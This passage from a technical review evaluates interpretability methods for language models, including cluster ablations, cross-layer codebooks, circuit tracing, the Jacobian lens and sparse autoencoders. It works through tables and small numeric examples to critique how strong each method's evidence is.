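In another comparison, annotators rated LACOAT at least as useful as two other methods for 89% of samples. This figure includes ties, so LACOAT would have scored 100% if everyone had rated all three methods equally. The annotators also saw LACOAT's clusters from three layers but the other methods' explanations from only one.

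The ablation test is better evidence because it measures the model's own predictions. The researchers subtracted the mean of the most influential cluster from RoBERTa's last-layer vector for the whole input, then had RoBERTa classify the result. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy after subtracting the cluster mean | Predictions changed | Predictions changed by a random vector |
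|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The subtraction may remove far more than a concept. If a review's vector is close to its cluster's mean, subtracting that mean leaves almost nothing, and RoBERTa might then give nearly every review the same label. If the two labels were equally common, accuracy would be about 50% and about half the predictions would change, which is close to the results for film reviews and toxic comments.

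A random vector is a weak control because it is usually almost at right angles to the review's vector, so subtracting it leaves most of the original information in place. A better control would be to subtract the mean of a different cluster with the same label. If this changed as many predictions as subtracting the mean of the review's own cluster, the specific cluster would explain nothing beyond the label.

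### A codebook that predicts a later layer

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, looked for concepts that connect two layers. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, assigns each token one of 400 learned code vectors, like the codebook method described earlier, but uses the codes to predict a higher layer instead of rebuilding the same one. It predicts layer 12 from layer 8 in BERT and RoBERTa, layer 32 from layer 28 in Llama-2-7B, and layer 36 from layer 32 in Qwen2.5-3B.

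If x is a token's vector at the lower layer, the encoder computes

z = (1 − α)x + α LN(Wx + b),

where LN rescales its input and the method learns α, which can't exceed 0.5. Keeping α small preserves much of the original vector, so the codes stay closer to the model's own representations. The method replaces z with a nearby code vector e, chosen at random during training from the five nearest, with closer ones more likely. A small transformer then predicts the higher layer's vector y. Training minimises

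‖y − ŷ‖² + 0.1 ‖z − e‖²,

where ŷ is the prediction. A code therefore groups tokens at layer 8 in a way that should help to predict layer 12. This doesn't require the same tokens to form a group at layer 12, so the method doesn't test whether clusters persist.

The codes depend on context as well as the word. RoBERTa's vector for "entertainment" received one code in a negative film review and another in a positive one. Negative reviews accounted for 91% of the tokens with the first code, and positive reviews accounted for 97% of those with the second.

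To test whether the codes matter, Garg and colleagues found each text's most influential token and looked up its code vector c. They then removed this direction from the lower-layer vector x that represents the whole text:

x′ = x − (x · c / ‖c‖²) c.

A separate probe trained on the unmodified vectors classified the result. The table shows how much the probe's accuracy fell, as a percentage of its original accuracy. The single-layer methods reconstruct the lower layer, and the cross-layer methods predict the higher layer.

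| Task and model | Clustering | Single-layer codebook | CLVQ-VAE | Single-layer SAE | Cross-layer SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 28.6% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 74.7% | 50.3% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 6.0% | 7.6% | 35.6% | 10.6% | 43.5% |
| Film reviews, Llama | 14.1% | 11.3% | 13.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Film reviews, Qwen | 22.8% | 29.6% | 30.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 38.3% | 1.1% | 32.8% | −0.7% | −0.6% |
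| Toxic comments, BERT | 15.8% | 10.2% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Toxic comments, Llama | 7.5% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic comments, Qwen | 23.6% | 28.8% | 30.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| News topics, RoBERTa | 46.7% | 86.1% | 86.4% | 81.8% | 54.9% |
| News topics, BERT | 10.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 64.4% | 55.2% |
| News topics, Llama | 4.7% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% | −0.1% |
| News topics, Qwen | 15.0% | 19.3% | 15.1% | 0.3% | −0.2% |

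CLVQ-VAE caused the largest fall in five of the twelve settings, more settings than any other method. But on film reviews with RoBERTa, the single-layer codebook did almost as well, so predicting layer 12 made hardly any difference there. Clustering did slightly better than CLVQ-VAE on film reviews with Llama, and both SAEs did far better on news topics with BERT.

Across all twelve settings, accuracy fell by an average of 31% with CLVQ-VAE and 26% with the single-layer codebook. About 90% of this difference comes from two settings, BERT on film reviews and RoBERTa on toxic comments. In the other ten, predicting the higher layer increased the drop in accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

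### How accuracy can fall below guessing

After the ablation on RoBERTa, the probe's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell from 87.8% to 5.9%. A probe with no information about sentiment would be right about half the time, so this one must still have had that information, but with the sign reversed.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate be something that all reviews share and the second be sentiment, with positive reviews above zero. A positive review has the vector x = (10, 2), and its most influential word has the code vector c = (10, 3). Then x · c = 106 and ‖c‖² = 109, so the ablation gives

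x′ ≈ (0.28, −0.92).

The sentiment coordinate is now negative, and almost all of the shared part is gone. The code vectors for RoBERTa's film reviews probably do have a large shared part, since their average cosine similarity is 0.75.

The size of the drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how important a concept is. Removing exactly the sentiment information would give (10, 0) and lower the probe's accuracy from 87.8% to about 50%, which is chance. This relative drop of 43% would be much smaller than the reported one, even though the ablation would be perfect.

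Garg and colleagues also tried removing other codes that the method had used elsewhere. This left the probe with 62% accuracy for RoBERTa on film reviews. Removing the identified code did more damage in eight of the nine settings tested. But the researchers favoured codes far from the identified one, which may often have come from texts with the opposite label. In the example, removing the code vector (10, −3) gives about (1.4, 4.6), which makes the review look more positive. Codes from other texts with the same label would be a stricter control.

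### What the ablations leave open

Measuring the probe also doesn't explain RoBERTa's behavior, because RoBERTa's later layers never processed the changed vector. The test shows only how the ablation affects what a probe can read at layer 8. By Harding's standard, it tests whether the vector carries information about the concept, but not whether RoBERTa uses that information. LACOAT measured the model's own predictions after ablation, as did Cho and colleagues after removing single-token latents.

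Garg and colleagues also removed ten directions for the SAEs but only one for clustering and the codebooks. The extra directions don't explain the SAEs' strong results on BERT's news topics, because removing one of the cross-layer SAE's directions still lowered accuracy by 59%.

Another difference may explain why removing SAE directions had almost no effect on Llama and Qwen. The SAEs subtract a constant vector, initially the average representation, before finding directions. The code vectors and cluster means still contain that average, so removing one takes out much of what all the texts share, while removing an SAE direction may not.

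The researchers chose layers 8 and 12 partly because of results on the same test. When they used layers 4 and 8 with RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 70.7% after the ablation instead of falling. On toxic comments, however, layers 4 and 8 produced a larger fall than layers 8 and 12. The main results are therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform at other depths.

Finally, the network that predicts the higher layer receives the encoder's uncompressed output as well as the codes, so it can predict layer 12 without relying much on the codes. Garg and colleagues argue that this lets the codes capture high-level concepts. When they removed the uncompressed output from the network's input, the codes had less effect in seven of nine settings. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy fell by 8% instead of 36%, about the same as for the single-layer codebook.

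### Guessing predictions from word clouds

Garg and colleagues also tested whether people could use the concepts to predict what the model would do, a stricter test than asking whether an explanation seems helpful. Fourteen annotators saw word clouds for 19 film reviews, but not the reviews, and guessed the model's label for each. They were right 78% of the time with word clouds from CLVQ-VAE and 54% with those from clustering, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

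The annotators agreed closely about the CLVQ-VAE clouds, so their 266 guesses aren't 266 independent pieces of evidence. A difference of 24 percentage points over 19 reviews amounts to about five reviews. A useful baseline would have shown only the most influential word, because someone who sees "superb" can guess that the label is positive without any cluster.

Some of the word clouds suggest why the model made a mistake. One review praised an actor's "decent imitation" of Marlon Brando's godfather, but the model labelled it negative. The cloud contained "fake", "parody", "imitation" and "ripped". Garg and colleagues infer that the model associates imitation with criticism. This would be a case of misrepresentation in Harding's sense. To confirm this, they would need to change the representation and see whether the model then labels the review positive.

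Language models also rated how well each method's concepts explained the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 3. CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, the cross-layer SAE 1.80 and clustering 1.68. The differences are small, and for news topics the models agreed only weakly about which method was best.

### Tracing circuits in larger models

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain an output by following the interactions among many latents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) did this with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder uses a sparse set of latents to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one latent can replace several near-copies at different layers.

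The researchers replace the model's feed-forward blocks with these latents and calculate how much each active latent contributes to the others and to the output. This produces a graph for a single prompt. Several latents often seem to play the same role, so the researchers group them by hand into larger units.

A companion paper from Anthropic, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph linked latents for Dallas to a group of latents for Texas, and linked that group to latents that promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas group with that of a group for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

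This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because the model's answer changed as the explanation predicted. It is also an example of misrepresentation, since the model answered as if Dallas were in California. But the evidence supports the group as a whole, not each latent in it. People also chose the group after looking at this prompt, so it could be a convenient unit for one explanation without being a unit the model uses everywhere.

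### Directions defined by their effect on words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduces the Jacobian lens. The lens finds a direction at each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary, which links layers without matching latents or training a dictionary. The direction for "Paris" is the one that, on average, most directly makes the model more likely to produce "Paris", immediately or later in the text.

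For each layer l, the researchers calculate

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t.

This matrix, J_l, measures how a small change to the hidden representation at layer l and position t affects the last layer's representation at the same or a later position t′, averaged over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The matrix W_U converts the last layer's representations into token scores, and the rows of W_U J_l are the tokens' directions at layer l.

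Suppose the direction for "Paris" at the last layer is (1, 0), and the layers after layer l rotate every vector 90° counterclockwise on average. The direction for "Paris" at layer l is then (0, −1), because the later layers rotate it to (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0, so comparing the two directions directly would not show that they are related. The Jacobian lens identifies both with "Paris" because they have the same effect on the output.

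This is looser than the consistency Nicolson and colleagues defined for concept vectors, which requires effects to match exactly on every input. The Jacobian lens requires only an average effect, so a direction may behave differently in some contexts.

The results suggest that these directions play a shared role across some of the network's layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gave mostly uninterpretable words in roughly the first third of the layers. In the middle layers, it gave words related to the model's reasoning, and in the final layers, words the model was about to produce. When the researchers asked the model to count to five and introspect, the lens gave words in the middle layers that included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

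The researchers also changed the representations by swapping the strengths of two words' directions while leaving the part of the vector at right angles to both unchanged. This comes closer to Harding's requirement than subtracting a whole cluster mean, although other information may share the same directions. When they broadly suppressed the strongest verbalizable directions, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

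The method selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so some effect on those words is unsurprising. The change in reasoning is better evidence that the model uses these directions for more than producing the next word. The lens also returns a ranked list of words for any vector, so readers risk finding themes in noise, as they do with clusters.

According to the paper, the lens is approximate and misses many concepts that take more than one token to express. Most of the model's representations lie outside the set the lens identifies. The results therefore support shared units for some concepts in some layers, but don't provide a dictionary of everything the model represents.

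### Comparisons with simple baselines

If SAE latents are the units a model uses, researchers might expect them to be particularly useful for detecting concepts and controlling the model's output. Results so far are mixed. Garg and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that SAEs don't consistently outperform baselines on practical tasks.

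Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested methods for detecting concepts in Gemma 2 models and for steering the text they write. One of the best methods for detection was the difference in means:

v = average representation with the concept − average representation without it.

For steering, simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than the other methods tested. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

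These comparisons don't prove that SAE latents are unrelated to the model's computation. The difference in means requires labelled examples, which an SAE doesn't need. A good detector, like an accurate probe, may also pick up information that the model doesn't use.

Successful steering has a similar limit as evidence, because adding a vector can make a model write about weddings even if the model doesn't normally use that vector to do so. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting points did about as well at causal editing as fully trained ones.

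An SAE would add more to an explanation if its latents predicted errors that researchers couldn't predict from the input words or a simple probe. For "waltzes", researchers would need to find a latent that is active when BERT treats a noun as a verb, use it to predict which other sentences BERT will reject, and correct those judgements by changing only that latent.
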